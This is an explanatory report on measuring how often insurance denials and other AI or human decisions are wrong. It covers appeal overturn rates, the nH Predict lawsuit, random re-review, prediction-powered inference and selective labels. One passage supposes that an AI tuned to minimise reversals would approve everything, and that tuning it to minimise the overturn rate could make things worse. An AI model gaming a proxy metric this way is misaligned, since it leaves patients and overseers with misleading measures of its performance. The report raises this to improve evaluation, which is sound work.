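| **Marketplace claims, 2024** | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% to 99.8% |

Assumptions can narrow the range, though a plausible one may not narrow it much. If patients who appeal have, on average, at least as strong a case as those who don't, insurers would have reversed at most 95% of the 820, and the upper bound falls from 99% to 95%. Arriving at a single number requires a guess about the 820. If insurers would have reversed 10% of them, the total is 25%, and if they would have reversed half, it is 58%. The Inspector General wrote only that the overturn rate "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed", which is about all the data can support.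 Measuring the rate requires someone to review the files of denials that nobody appealed, as the Inspector General's office did with a random sample in a 2022 report.

Scoring an AI against appeal results leaves the same gap. If an evaluator tested an AI on the 180 appealed denials, a program that approved everything would match 95% of the appeal decisions, and the evaluator wouldn't know how the AI or the program performs on the other 820.

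### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

The *Class Action Complaint* against UnitedHealth begins by alleging that the company knowingly used an AI model with "a 90% error rate". The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the claim, and the number has since circulated widely, most recently in a social media post in September 2026.

The basis for it comes 37 paragraphs into the original complaint, where the plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief" (a legal phrase for what they believe but can't yet prove) that insurers or administrative law judges reverse over 90% of denials. They must mean 90% of the denials that patients appeal, because they also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Potter, a critic of the industry, reads the figure the same way.

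The 90% is therefore an overturn rate. By the plaintiffs' numbers, appeals have reversed 0.18% of denials, and the share that would be reversed if all were appealed could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. An error rate for the whole system would also have to count its approvals. naviHealth denied 14% of requests for nursing facility admission in June 2024, so even if all those denials were wrong, wrongful denials would make up 14% of its decisions on those requests.

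The plaintiffs took their 0.2% appeal rate from a KFF study of a different insurance market, ACA marketplace plans in 2021, whose patients were mostly under 65 and were disputing bills for past treatment. In Medicare Advantage, the appeal rate was already 7.5% in 2019, and the Inspector General's rate for nursing facility admissions, 18%, is 90 times the plaintiffs' figure. (Plaintiffs in a similar suit against the insurer Humana use the same 90% and 0.2%, according to JD Supra.) Even at these higher rates, most patients don't appeal. But the higher rates help the plaintiffs in one respect, because they mean that insurers are known to have reversed a substantial share of denials, 17% for nursing facility admissions, rather than 0.2%.

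In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict refuses anyone care. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) can approve care but can't deny it, and they refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians. Only the physicians issue denials, and the memorandum says they do so without relying on nH Predict. It also says that coordinators use the tool to plan discharges but have not used it for prior authorization since May 2023.

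If this is accurate, the Inspector General's 97% measures the decisions of naviHealth's physicians rather than nH Predict, because it concerns prior authorization in June 2024. That would not reassure a developer who hoped to train an AI on those decisions, since the insurers themselves reversed nearly all of the ones that patients challenged.

Under this account, the tool could also influence denials indirectly. Once a patient is in a nursing facility, coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews of whether the stay is still necessary. An earlier review lets a physician end the stay sooner, even if the physician never looks at the projection. UnitedHealth says the coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment, while the plaintiffs allege that staff had to keep stays within 1% of the projection.

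The lawsuit may establish who made the denials but not whether they were right. In February 2025 the judge dismissed every claim except breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Most of the dismissed claims would have required the court to decide matters that the Medicare Act reserves for Medicare's own process, including whether the plaintiffs were entitled to more care. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions, which a jury could decide without determining whether the denials were correct.

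On March 9, 2026, a federal court ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs a wide range of documents about its AI-driven claims processes, according to a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies nearly all of the allegations and objects that some of the plaintiffs' denial figures seem to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market instead of UnitedHealth's own plans.

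At that point the court had not certified a class, so the case still covered only the named plaintiffs. The magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for certification and the parties until March 2027 to finish gathering facts. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

### Why appealed denials differ from the rest

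The 95% overturn rate isn't a safe estimate for unappealed denials, because patients don't choose at random whether to appeal. Most obviously, patients with stronger cases are more likely to appeal. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 300 of them wrongful, and appeals always reach the right answer. If appealing takes hours of paperwork, perhaps 95 patients with wrongful denials and 5 of the others appeal, so the overturn rate is 95%. If the insurer then puts an appeal button on its website, and 250 patients with wrongful denials and 250 of the others press it, the overturn rate drops to 50%, although the insurer's decisions haven't changed.

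This makes any trend harder to interpret. The New York researchers took the rise in appeals and in reversals as a sign that "upstream oversight may not be functioning as intended". That is plausible, because if the extra appeals had come from people with weaker cases, the overturn rate should have fallen. But patients and doctors may also have become better at writing appeals, and they now have AI tools to help them.

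The strength of the appealed cases can't be the whole explanation, or insurers with very few appeals would tend to have very high overturn rates. Patients of Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, appealed only 1.6% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, the lowest rate among the insurers KFF compared. Kaiser also had the lowest overturn rate, at 51%.

Appealing takes energy, knowledge and usually a helpful doctor. A 91-year-old with a broken leg may have a strong case but be unable to appeal. Awareness of the right to external review also varies by type of insurance. In the KFF survey, 58% of people with Medicare knew of it, compared with 45% of those with Medicaid (the public programme for people with low incomes) and 34% of those with marketplace plans.

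Unequal resources can bias the corrections. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 patients in each of two groups. Forty patients appeal in the first group and only 10 in the second, and all of them win. The insurer then corrects 40 mistakes in its records for the first group and 10 for the second. An AI trained on those records would learn to avoid more of the mistakes that harm the first group, and an auditor who counted reversals would think the second group had been treated better.

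Missing documents also affect who appeals. If a denial letter says a test result is missing, the doctor can send the result and expect to win. A doctor who has already sent everything has less reason to appeal.

Settlement removes cases as well. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explained why we can learn little about disputes in general from the cases that reach a verdict. Suppose a patient and an insurer are fighting over a $20,000 bill, a trial would cost each side $3,000, and settling costs nothing. Going to trial makes sense to both only if the patient's estimate of the chance of winning exceeds the insurer's by more than 30 percentage points ($6,000 / $20,000). When the facts clearly favour either side, the two estimates will be similar and the parties settle. The estimates are most likely to differ by that much in close cases.

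If the cases that go to trial are mostly close ones, each side should win about half of them. In Priest and Klein's model, this is roughly true whether 10% or 90% of all disputes favoured the patient, provided both sides have equal amounts at stake and predict the result fairly well. If the insurer has more to lose, perhaps because other patients would cite the verdict, it will settle the cases it expects to lose, and patients will win fewer than half of the cases that go to trial.

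An internal reversal works much like a settlement, in that the insurer concedes the cases it expects to lose and external reviewers get the rest. Careful and careless insurers might therefore both have overturn rates of 46% or 53% at external review. The comparison with settlements fits only loosely, because a review costs the patient far less than a trial and because overturn rates are not all close to half, ranging from 7.3% for one genetic test to more than 78% for home health care. But it does explain why the overturn rate at external review is a poor estimate of how many denials are wrong.

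### What a reversal means

The bounds so far describe denials that would be overturned on appeal. These denials were not necessarily wrongful, because an insurer can have good reasons to reverse a denial that was correct at the time.

One reason is new evidence. KFF notes that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked the necessary documents. Suppose a policy covers a scan if a blood test is abnormal, and the doctor's office forgets to attach the result. The insurer denies the scan, then approves it when the office appeals with the abnormal result. The denial was wrongful on the facts of the case, because the patient was entitled to the scan all along, but the reviewer decided correctly given what was in the file.

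An evaluator scoring an AI has to separate denials that were wrong on the original file from denials overturned because the appeal added information. Suppose a scan was denied because the file lacked a blood test result, then approved on appeal once the result was supplied. If the AI receives only the original file and the appeal result serves as the right answer, an AI that approves scans without checking for a blood test scores a point, and one that notices the missing result loses one. The best response to that file was probably to ask for the result, which is neither an approval nor a denial. A fair test needs the file exactly as it stood on the day of the first decision, plus a record of what the appeal added.

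The facts can also change before an appeal is decided. A patient who could safely have gone home on Monday may develop an infection by Friday, and an appeal decided on Friday may take the infection into account. In other cases, an insurer may pay because arguing over a small claim costs more than the claim. If a third of the 171 reversals in the nursing facility example happened for either of these reasons, the lower bound on wrongful denials would fall from 17% to 11%.

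Some denials are reversed because the coverage policy was bad, even though the insurer applied it correctly. A study of genetic tests, reported by Becker's Payer Issues, suggested that high overturn rates may come from coverage policies that lag behind the clinical evidence. An external reviewer who follows the newer evidence may reverse a denial that followed the policy. An AI trained on that reversal would learn to depart from the policy. This might be better for patients, but the evaluator should know whether the AI has learned to apply the policy or to correct it.

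An unsuccessful appeal doesn't prove the denial right either, because the reviewer on appeal may misread a clause the same way the first reviewer did, particularly if both work for the same insurer. The nine denials that the insurers upheld could therefore also be wrongful, which would raise the upper bound from 99% to 100%.

Appeal data contain no wrongful approvals. A patient who receives treatment that the policy doesn't cover has no reason to complain, and an insurer doesn't appeal its own approval. The imaginary AI from the beginning decided 1,000 requests and issued 115 denials, 45 of them wrongful. It also made 30 wrongful approvals. If patients appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of those appeals, the evaluator would see about 20 reversals and miss the other 25 wrongful denials and all 30 wrongful approvals. The evaluator might also conclude that 95% of the AI's denials were wrong,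 when the true figure was 39%.

An AI tuned to minimise reversals could succeed by approving everything, since no one would appeal. Tuning it to minimise the *overturn rate* could be worse, because the insurer could lower that rate by denying more people with hopeless cases who appeal anyway, or by conceding strong cases before a formal appeal begins.

Reversed denials are more useful for finding errors that the AI shares with the insurer than for calculating error rates. An evaluator could collect 100 denials that independent reviewers overturned because the insurer had misread its policy, give the AI the original files, and count how many it also denies. If it denies 70, it shares many of the insurer's errors. The test can't show how common such errors are among all denials, and it would miss errors that affect only people who never appeal.

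### Training models on appeal results

Some developers already use the outcomes of external appeals as training labels. Gartner assembled a public collection of 8,311 documents on US health insurance, including laws, coverage rules and summaries of appeals, and trained models to predict whether an external appeal would succeed. The training cases came from three public databases, one in New York and two in California, with 73,987 case descriptions in all.

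Many of the descriptions reveal the outcome of the appeal. One describes a seventeen-month-old boy with breathing and heart-rhythm problems whose parents wanted their insurer to pay for a protective drug, then states the reviewing physician's finding that the denial should be overturned. A model trained on the full text could score well by looking for such statements, but it would be useless to parents who hadn't appealed yet. Gartner therefore went through 1,000 descriptions by hand and marked the parts that a patient could have known before appealing. One model learned from these to extract such parts from the remaining descriptions, and another learned to flag descriptions too vague to support a prediction, such as "My hospital stay was denied".

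On 9,745 test cases, the best models were right about 74% of the time. Always predicting that the denial would stand would have been right 53% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 OpenAI model given only two examples, did no better. The short descriptions therefore help predict the result, even though they omit most of what the reviewers saw, such as medical charts and contract terms.

Gartner intended the models for patients deciding whether to appeal and for regulators, who could require faster review of denials likely to be overturned. For some treatments, outcomes are consistent enough that a prediction can be useful without much detail about the case. Among state-regulated commercial plans in California, external reviewers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials of Harvoni, a drug for hepatitis C.

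Gartner warns against using the models to judge whether a case *merits* reversal, as opposed to predicting what a reviewer will decide. That use would be "misguided", because past outcomes encode biases that Gartner could not adequately correct for. For example, reviewers upheld nearly 93% of the melanoma test denials between 2019 and 2023, so a model trained on their decisions would predict that the next appeal will fail too, even if the evidence for the test has improved since. A patient who believes the prediction may not appeal, and then the next version of the dataset will contain no sign that the outcome might now be different.

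Gartner also fears that companies could repurpose the models to semi-automate the review of appeals. An insurer that did this would replace the review with a forecast of the outside reviewer's decision. The forecast would be least reliable for the people least represented in the data. Most of the cases come from people over 50 with commercial plans in New York and California, and all come from people who reached an external appeal. The four-state researchers estimate that fewer than 1% of patients even exhaust their insurer's own appeals process.

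## Independent re-review of a random sample

Patients choose which denials to appeal, so appeal results are weak evidence about the rest. An evaluator can instead use *independent adjudication*, in which outside reviewers who have no stake in the result decide a random sample of files again without seeing the original decisions. This is slow and expensive, so most evaluators can afford it only for a small sample, and the design details matter a great deal.

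### Setting up the re-review

The sample needs approvals as well as denials, or it will contain no wrongful approvals. But a plain random draw is wasteful when one decision is rare. The imaginary AI from the beginning approved 885 of 1,000 requests, 30 of them wrongly, and denied 115, 45 of them wrongly. A random 200 of those files would include only about 23 denials. An evaluator would learn more about the denials by drawing 100 files of each kind, and would expect to find errors in about 3.4% of the approvals and 39.1% of the denials. To get the overall error rate, the evaluator weights each figure by its share of all decisions:

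0.885 × 3.4% + 0.115 × 39.1% = 7.5%

A simple average of the two would give 21%, nearly three times the true rate.

Each reviewer should get the file as it stood on the day of the first decision, without the insurer's decision, its reasons or the AI's recommendation. Someone who has just read that a request failed for lack of an X-ray will probably look for the X-ray, and may never ask whether the policy requires one. Hiding the decision is pointless if reviewers know that the insurer denied every request in the sample, which is another reason to include approvals.

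Before the review starts, the evaluator has to write down the standard reviewers will apply, including whether the insurer's internal guidelines count and what to do about a missing document. Otherwise each reviewer will settle these questions alone, and it will be hard to tell whether two reviewers disagree about a patient or about the rules.

At least two reviewers should decide each file separately before discussing it, and the evaluator should report how often these initial decisions agreed. Reviewers from different institutions are less likely to misread a file in the same way.

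Some files don't contain enough information to judge the decision either way. If reviewers have to choose, the results won't distinguish their guesses from their firm judgments. It's better to let them answer "indeterminate" and then calculate the results twice, counting those files first as correct and then as wrongful. If reviewers of 100 denials find 15 wrongful, 75 correct and 10 indeterminate, the wrongful share of the sample is between 15% and 25%.

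### One week of denials in June 2019

HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) follows part of this design. The Inspector General's office obtained a list of the 12,452 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. It drew 250 at random and dropped three that did not belong in the study. Experts in Medicare's coverage rules read every file and sent the ones that depended on medical necessity to physicians.

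They estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the traditional public programme would probably have approved them. That is about 1,631 denials in one week, or nearly 85,000 in a year if every week were the same.

Many of these denials came from criteria that the insurers had added themselves. One insurer refused an MRI to a 91-year-old with worsening back pain because the patient had not completed six weeks of treatment, a condition that Medicare's rule on MRIs doesn't contain. An AI trained on this insurer's decisions could easily learn the extra condition. Other denials look more like mistakes. An insurer refused Botox for a patient with incontinence because it lacked records of earlier Botox treatment, but the records were already in the file.

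The approximate 95% margin of error for a share p in a simple random sample of n files is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.133 and n = 247, the margin is 4.2 percentage points, for a range of about 9% to 17.5%. HHS OIG's range is wider, 8.9% to 19.3%, because the office took relatively few files from the insurers with the most denials, to spare them some paperwork. Each file from the two largest insurers therefore represents about 104 denials, compared with about 21 for the nine smallest. With such uneven weights, 247 files give about as much precision as 175 evenly drawn ones, for which the formula gives a margin of 5 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many files.

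The margin of error covers only sampling error, and the review had other weaknesses. The files contained the insurer's reasons for the denial, so the reviewers were not blinded. A physician's judgment that care was unnecessary was also normally final, while a judgment that it was necessary had to be confirmed by a panel of three. Suppose that physicians review 100 denials, that 20 of them involve necessary care, and that physicians misjudge one in ten files of each kind. The panel can catch the eight cases where unnecessary care was judged necessary, but nobody rechecks the two where necessary care was judged unnecessary. This procedure tends to make the estimate too low.

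The choice of standard may push the other way. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first. Medicare's rule says there is no general requirement to try other tests before a CT scan, so the reviewers counted the request as meeting the rules. But Medicare officials told the Inspector General that insurers may add evidence-based criteria that don't contradict Medicare's own, and the existing guidance was too vague to determine whether this one did. A reader who accepts such criteria would put the share of wrongful denials below 13%. (HHS OIG lists its recommendation that Medicare clarify the matter as implemented in September 2023, so a repeat of the study today would apply a clearer standard.)

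Because the office sampled only denials, the study can't show the insurers' overall error rate. Insurers denied about 5% of prior authorization requests in 2018, so wrongful denials would have made up roughly 0.7% of all decisions. The number of wrongful approvals is unknown.

The office also sampled denied bills for care that patients had already received, and estimated that 18% of those denials were wrong. Most of the wrong denials came from human error or faulty software. One insurer's system had picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, and the insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other bills. A random sample is good at uncovering faults like this one, because finding one affected bill can lead the insurer to all the others.

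### Why 13% is so far below 80%

A wrongful denial rate of 13% in Medicare Advantage is compatible with insurers reversing about 80% of appealed denials, because the 13% is a share of all denials. Patients and doctors appeal so few denials that insurers reversed only about 9% of all denials in 2024.

The gap is good evidence that the 80% figure doesn't apply to denials that nobody appealed. If insurers had been wrong in 80% of all denials, a random sample of 247 files would be very unlikely to show a rate of 13%, even with some bias in the review.

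The Inspector General's sample suggests that insurers reversed only about a fifth of their wrongful denials within three months. An estimated 2.8% of denials were wrongful and reversed in that time, and 10.5% were wrongful and not reversed. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract 9% from 13% and conclude that appeals catch most wrongful denials. Insurers did reverse every wrongful denial in the sample that somebody appealed, so the appeals process worked for the patients who used it.

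Some reversals probably involve denials that the Inspector General's reviewers would have called correct. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 86,193 of 1.5 million prior authorization denials on appeal, or 5.7%, which is twice the 2.8% in the sample. Perhaps half of the reversals, then, depended on new evidence or were concessions by the insurer. This comparison is weak evidence because the two figures cover different years and somewhat different insurers, and 5.7% is the top of the 95% range for the 2.8%.

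The Inspector General's reviewers also worked only from the records the insurers had sent them, whereas an appeal can add new evidence, such as a missing test result.

The 13% figure combines many services, from walkers to MRIs, and the sample was too small to estimate a share for each. The share of denials that were wrongful could be much higher than 13% for nursing facility admissions, where insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials in June 2024. The overall share may also have changed since 2019.

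### When the reviewers are too lenient

Random selection doesn't help if the reviewers overlook the errors the evaluator wants to find. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, decides appeals from veterans the department has denied disability compensation or other benefits. A veteran who loses there can appeal to an independent court. For nearly 15 years, the Board picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and had a team of full-time attorneys check them for legal errors. When the attorneys found one, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

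The Board used the results to report an accuracy rate of 91% to 95%. Ho and Marcus report in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research) that when veterans appealed decisions the attorneys had found free of error, the court reversed or returned three-quarters of them.

These figures contradict each other less than they seem to, because veterans choose which decisions to take to court, presumably the weaker ones. But Ho and Marcus also compared the attorneys with the court on the same decisions, which removes the selection problem. The attorneys found defective reasoning at one-sixth the court's rate.

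The random selection also made it possible to test whether the review improved decisions. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compares reviewed and unreviewed decisions using records of nearly 600,000 cases. Veterans appealed both groups at about the same rate, and the court sent both back at about the same rate. If the attorneys had been finding the errors that concerned the court, and the judges had been fixing them, the court should have sent back a smaller share of the reviewed decisions. An insurer could test its own quality team the same way, by having the team correct a random half of the insurer's draft denials and then comparing how the two halves fare at external review.

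The Board's definition of an error explains much of the discrepancy. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the reviewing attorneys defer to the judges' discretion and look only for "undebatable" errors. An error counts only if most of the attorneys and their chief agree on it. In fiscal year 2022 they found errors in 144 of 1,779 draft decisions under the Board's newer appeals system, which gave an accuracy rate of 91.9%. The sample was seven times as large as the Inspector General's sample of prior authorization denials, and the Board put its margin of error at about 1.5 points. The Board therefore had a fairly precise estimate of how many decisions contained undebatable errors, but this did not measure how many decisions were wrong.

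The Board also had reasons to count errors leniently. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* notes that the Board's performance measures affect its funding. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the programme served mainly to reassure Congress.

It would be wrong to treat the court as the truth instead. Its usual order is a remand, which sends the case back to the Board for more work without deciding whether the veteran should get the benefit. Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review*, found that about four-fifths of the court's remands fault the Board for explaining its decision inadequately. Such remands have only a weak connection with changes in the final result, and decades of them had not changed the rate at which the Board grants claims. The court's own judges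 also differ widely in how they apply the requirement. (Ames, a former head of the Board's quality review office, co-wrote both this critique of the court and the studies of the Board.)

Neither number measures how many veterans the Board wrongly refused. The attorneys looked for indefensible mistakes in a judge's draft, and the court mostly looked for gaps in the explanation. To estimate how many refusals were wrong, someone would have to decide a random sample of the claims afresh, without the judge's draft. The Board has at least stopped calling its figure an accuracy rate and now calls it the "quality assurance rate", according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a web page that tracks what happened to GAO's recommendations.

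### When the reviewers can't tell either

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* shows how a new panel can change the evaluation of an AI. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with advice from an AI, at least four weeks apart. The X-rays came from a public repository, and the AI was trained on the repository's labels for other images.

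Measured against the repository's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's advice, a statistically significant gain. The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the images without seeing the labels, the AI's answers or one another's grades. After discussing their disagreements, the panel judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate, even though the researchers had left out every image that the repository graded as borderline. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with the AI's advice, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

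Correcting the labels explains little of the change in the AI's apparent benefit. On the same 27 images, the gain could have been chance even when scored with the repository's labels. Dropping the other 23 images mattered more. Under the repository's labels, a comparison of each student's answers before and after seeing the advice showed accuracy rising by 7.7 percentage points on the indeterminate images and by only 2.5 points on the clear ones. The AI had mostly moved students towards the repository's answer on images where the panel saw no clear answer.

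The researchers also kept all 50 images and counted the indeterminate ones first as healthy and then as diseased. The gain was indistinguishable from chance both times, which makes the result more convincing. However, 21 of the 27 clear images showed disease, so plain accuracy mostly reflects how the students did on diseased knees. If healthy and diseased knees count equally, the advice improved accuracy by 4.6 points on the clear images, nearly as much as under the repository's labels. Half of that figure depends on six images, so it isn't conclusive.

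It is also uncertain whether the panel's grades were more accurate than the repository's. Before their discussion, the three readers agreed only slightly better than chance on the five-grade scale, with a kappa of 0.18. Their grades were also more severe on average than the repository's, possibly because of different grading habits. They settled disagreements by discussion instead of a fixed rule, so images with the same initial grades sometimes received different final grades.

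An insurer's evaluator could easily get a similar result. If independent physicians can't tell whether the policy is met in half of the files, the policy probably doesn't determine the right decision in those cases. An AI's agreement with past reviewers on such files shows only that it has learned which decision the reviewers usually made.

### Checking only the disagreements

Re-reviewing every file is expensive, so an evaluator may send experts only the files on which the AI and the human label differ. That check misses every error the AI shares with the human label, which can make the AI look much more accurate than it is.

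Suppose that an AI and the human labels agree on 900 of 1,000 cases, and that 90 of those are shared errors. The experts examine the 100 disagreements and find that the AI was right in 60. The cases break down as follows:

| | Cases | AI right | Human right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agree, both right** | 810 | 810 | 810 |
| **Agree, both wrong** | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| **Disagree, AI right** | 60 | 60 | 0 |
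| **Disagree, human right** | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 870 | 850 |

The evaluator assumes that all 900 agreements were correct, adds the 60, and reports that the AI is 96% accurate. Its true accuracy is 87%. The reported error rate is 4% and the real one is 13%, so more than two-thirds of the AI's mistakes are missing from the report.

Checking only disagreements does correctly measure the AI's lead over the humans. By the same calculation, the humans appear to be 94% accurate when they are really 85% accurate, but the AI's lead of two percentage points is correct because shared errors affect both scores equally. An insurer can therefore save money by checking only disagreements if it just wants to know whether the AI decides better than its reviewers, but not if it wants to tell patients or regulators how often the AI is wrong.

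The evaluator can fix this by also sending the experts some of the cases where the AI and the human agreed. A random 100 of these 900 cases would contain about ten shared errors, enough to reveal a problem. The evaluator would then estimate the AI's accuracy at about 87%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Courvoisier and colleagues did not take this step when they rechecked the rheumatology summaries.

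The experts shouldn't know which files are disputed. If they do, they may assume that two deciders who reached the same answer are probably right, and read the other files less carefully.

### Correcting many cheap answers with a few trusted ones

An evaluator with a few hundred trusted decisions often has thousands of cheap ones as well, such as human labels or the verdicts of an AI auditor. Latent class models can combine several cheap sources without any trusted answers, but only under assumptions about how their errors are related. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a method that uses the trusted cases to measure the error in the cheap answers and then subtracts it:

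estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(Xᵢ) + (1/n) × Σ (Yⱼ − f(Xⱼ))

The first term is the average of the cheap answers f(Xᵢ) over all N cases. The second term, which the paper calls the *rectifier*, is the average difference between the cheap answers and the experts' answers Yⱼ over the n cases that experts re-reviewed.

Suppose that an AI auditor reads 20,000 denials and marks 30% of them as wrongful. Experts then re-review a random 400 without seeing the auditor's marks:

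| | Experts: wrongful | Experts: correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor: wrongful** | 72 | 60 |
| **Auditor: correct** | 8 | 260 |

In this sample, the auditor marked 132 denials (33%) as wrongful and the experts marked 80 (20%), so the auditor's figure was 13 points too high. The auditor marked 30% of all denials as wrongful, and subtracting 13 points gives an estimate of 17%. This is lower than the experts' 20% because the random sample happened to include a larger share of suspicious files than the full set of denials, and the method allows for the difference.

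In this example, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of 3.9 points, the same as an estimate from the experts' answers alone. The auditor makes so many mistakes that correcting for them adds as much noise as the extra cases remove. With a worse auditor, the margin would be wider than if the evaluator had ignored the auditor.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying each of the auditor's marks in the formula by a weight, λ, calculated from the data. Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 uses only the experts' answers. Here the best weight is about 0.52, which gives an estimate of 18.5% and a margin of 3.1 points. If the auditor's marks were useless, λ would fall to about zero and the evaluator would lose almost nothing by including them.

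*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of trusted cases an evaluator needs falls by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between the untrusted answers and the trusted ones. For this auditor R² is about 0.37, so about 250 expert reviews would be enough instead of 400.

The same method can start from whether the AI matched the human label in each past case, and use expert review of the sample to check whether the AI was actually right. In the example with 90 shared errors, the agreement rate is 90%. The rectifier subtracts nine points for the shared errors and adds six for the disagreements that the AI got right, which gives the true accuracy of 87%. But the old labels save hardly any expert work, because the R² between agreement and correctness is only about 0.07. The AI is right in 90% of the cases where it matches the reviewers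 and in 60% of the cases where it doesn't, so knowing whether it matched them adds little information about whether it was right.

The method's main advantage, as Egami and Shin point out, is that it assumes nothing about the errors in the AI auditor's answers. The auditor can be biased, or share every one of the insurer's mistakes, and the correction will still work. But the evaluator has to control how the trusted cases are drawn, and the trusted answers have to be true. A set of appealed denials fails the first condition because patients chose which cases to appeal. Trusted answers from the Board's attorneys would fail the second. The method would then correct the auditor's estimate towards the share of decisions without undebatable errors, and give it a misleadingly small margin of error.

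## Outcomes that are seen only for approved cases

A second review can show whether a refused insurance request met the policy, but it can't show whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. A bail judge learns whether a defendant will return to court only if the defendant is released, and an insurer that refuses a scan doesn't learn what the scan would have shown.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Let X be the recorded facts of a case, D the human decision (1 if approved, 0 if refused) and Y the outcome that would follow an approval (here 1 for default, 0 for repayment). *Selective labels* are data that contain X and D for every case, but Y only where D = 1.

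A model that learns from past loans therefore estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the default risk of applicants with record X whom a loan officer approved. An evaluator needs P(Y = 1 | X), the risk of all applicants with that record, whether or not they were approved. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these two probabilities are not the same, and the difference can be large.

### Older names for the problem

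Lenders have long known about this problem, and they call the attempt to use refused applications in building a credit score *reject inference*. According to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), reject inference is typically the last step in developing a scorecard, and its benefits remain questionable.

Medical researchers call their version of this problem *verification bias*. A man usually has a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his result on a blood test, the PSA test, is above a threshold, so researchers know little about cancer in men below it. In an invented example, 1,000 men take the test. All 100 men above the threshold have a biopsy, and 60 have cancer. Doctors also biopsy 90 of the 900 men below the threshold, and 3 have cancer. Among the biopsied men, the test catches 60 of 63 cancers, a sensitivity of 95%.

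Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that it takes the proportion of ill patients among those whom doctors verified and applies it to the rest. Three cancers in 90 men become 30 in 900, and the estimated sensitivity falls to 60 out of 90, or 67%. The test's specificity, the share of healthy men it clears, rises from 69% to 96%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* states more generally that sensitivity looks too high and specificity too low if doctors verify only positive results. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a breast cancer test, the correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

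The corrected figure in the example depends heavily on the three men below the threshold whose biopsies found cancer. If there had been two such men, the estimated sensitivity would be 75%, and if there had been four, it would be 60%. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found that such corrections work poorly when the test misses few cases. The correction also goes wrong if doctors chose the 90 men for an unrecorded reason, such as a family history of cancer, because the other 810 men would then probably have less cancer.

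### A comparison with 100 unknown loans

Suppose that loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of those borrowers default, a rate of 10%. An AI would also approve 600 of the same applicants, but not quite the same ones:

| | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| **Officers and AI approve** | 500 | 40 |
| **Officers approve, AI refuses** | 100 | 20 |
| **Officers refuse, AI approves** | 100 | unknown |
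| **Officers and AI refuse** | 300 | unknown |

If d of the 100 added borrowers would default, the AI's default rate is (40 + d) / 600. That rate could be anywhere from 6.7%, if they would all repay, to 23.3%, if none would. The AI swaps 100 loans with 20 defaults for 100 loans with d defaults, so it does better than the officers only if fewer than 20 of the added borrowers would default. The 300 applicants whom both the AI and the officers refuse do not affect the comparison.

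D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a graduate student while consulting for a company that made very small loans. He could look up whether a borrower had repaid when the AI was stricter than the loan officers, but not when it was more lenient, because no loan had been made. In general, the width of the range is proportional to the share of applicants whom the humans refuse and the AI approves. The range is narrow for an AI that rarely overturns a refusal, but such an AI also can't help many of the good borrowers whom the officers wrongly turned away.

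### Four repairs

The simplest fix is to score the AI only on the loans that the officers approved. Of the 500 it would also approve, 40 defaulted, so its default rate is 8% against the officers' 10%. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, call dropping refused applicants a frequent solution in credit scoring. The AI can evidently identify bad risks among people the officers approved, because the 100 borrowers it would have refused defaulted at a rate of 20%. But this score contains no evidence about whether it can identify good risks among people the officers refused.

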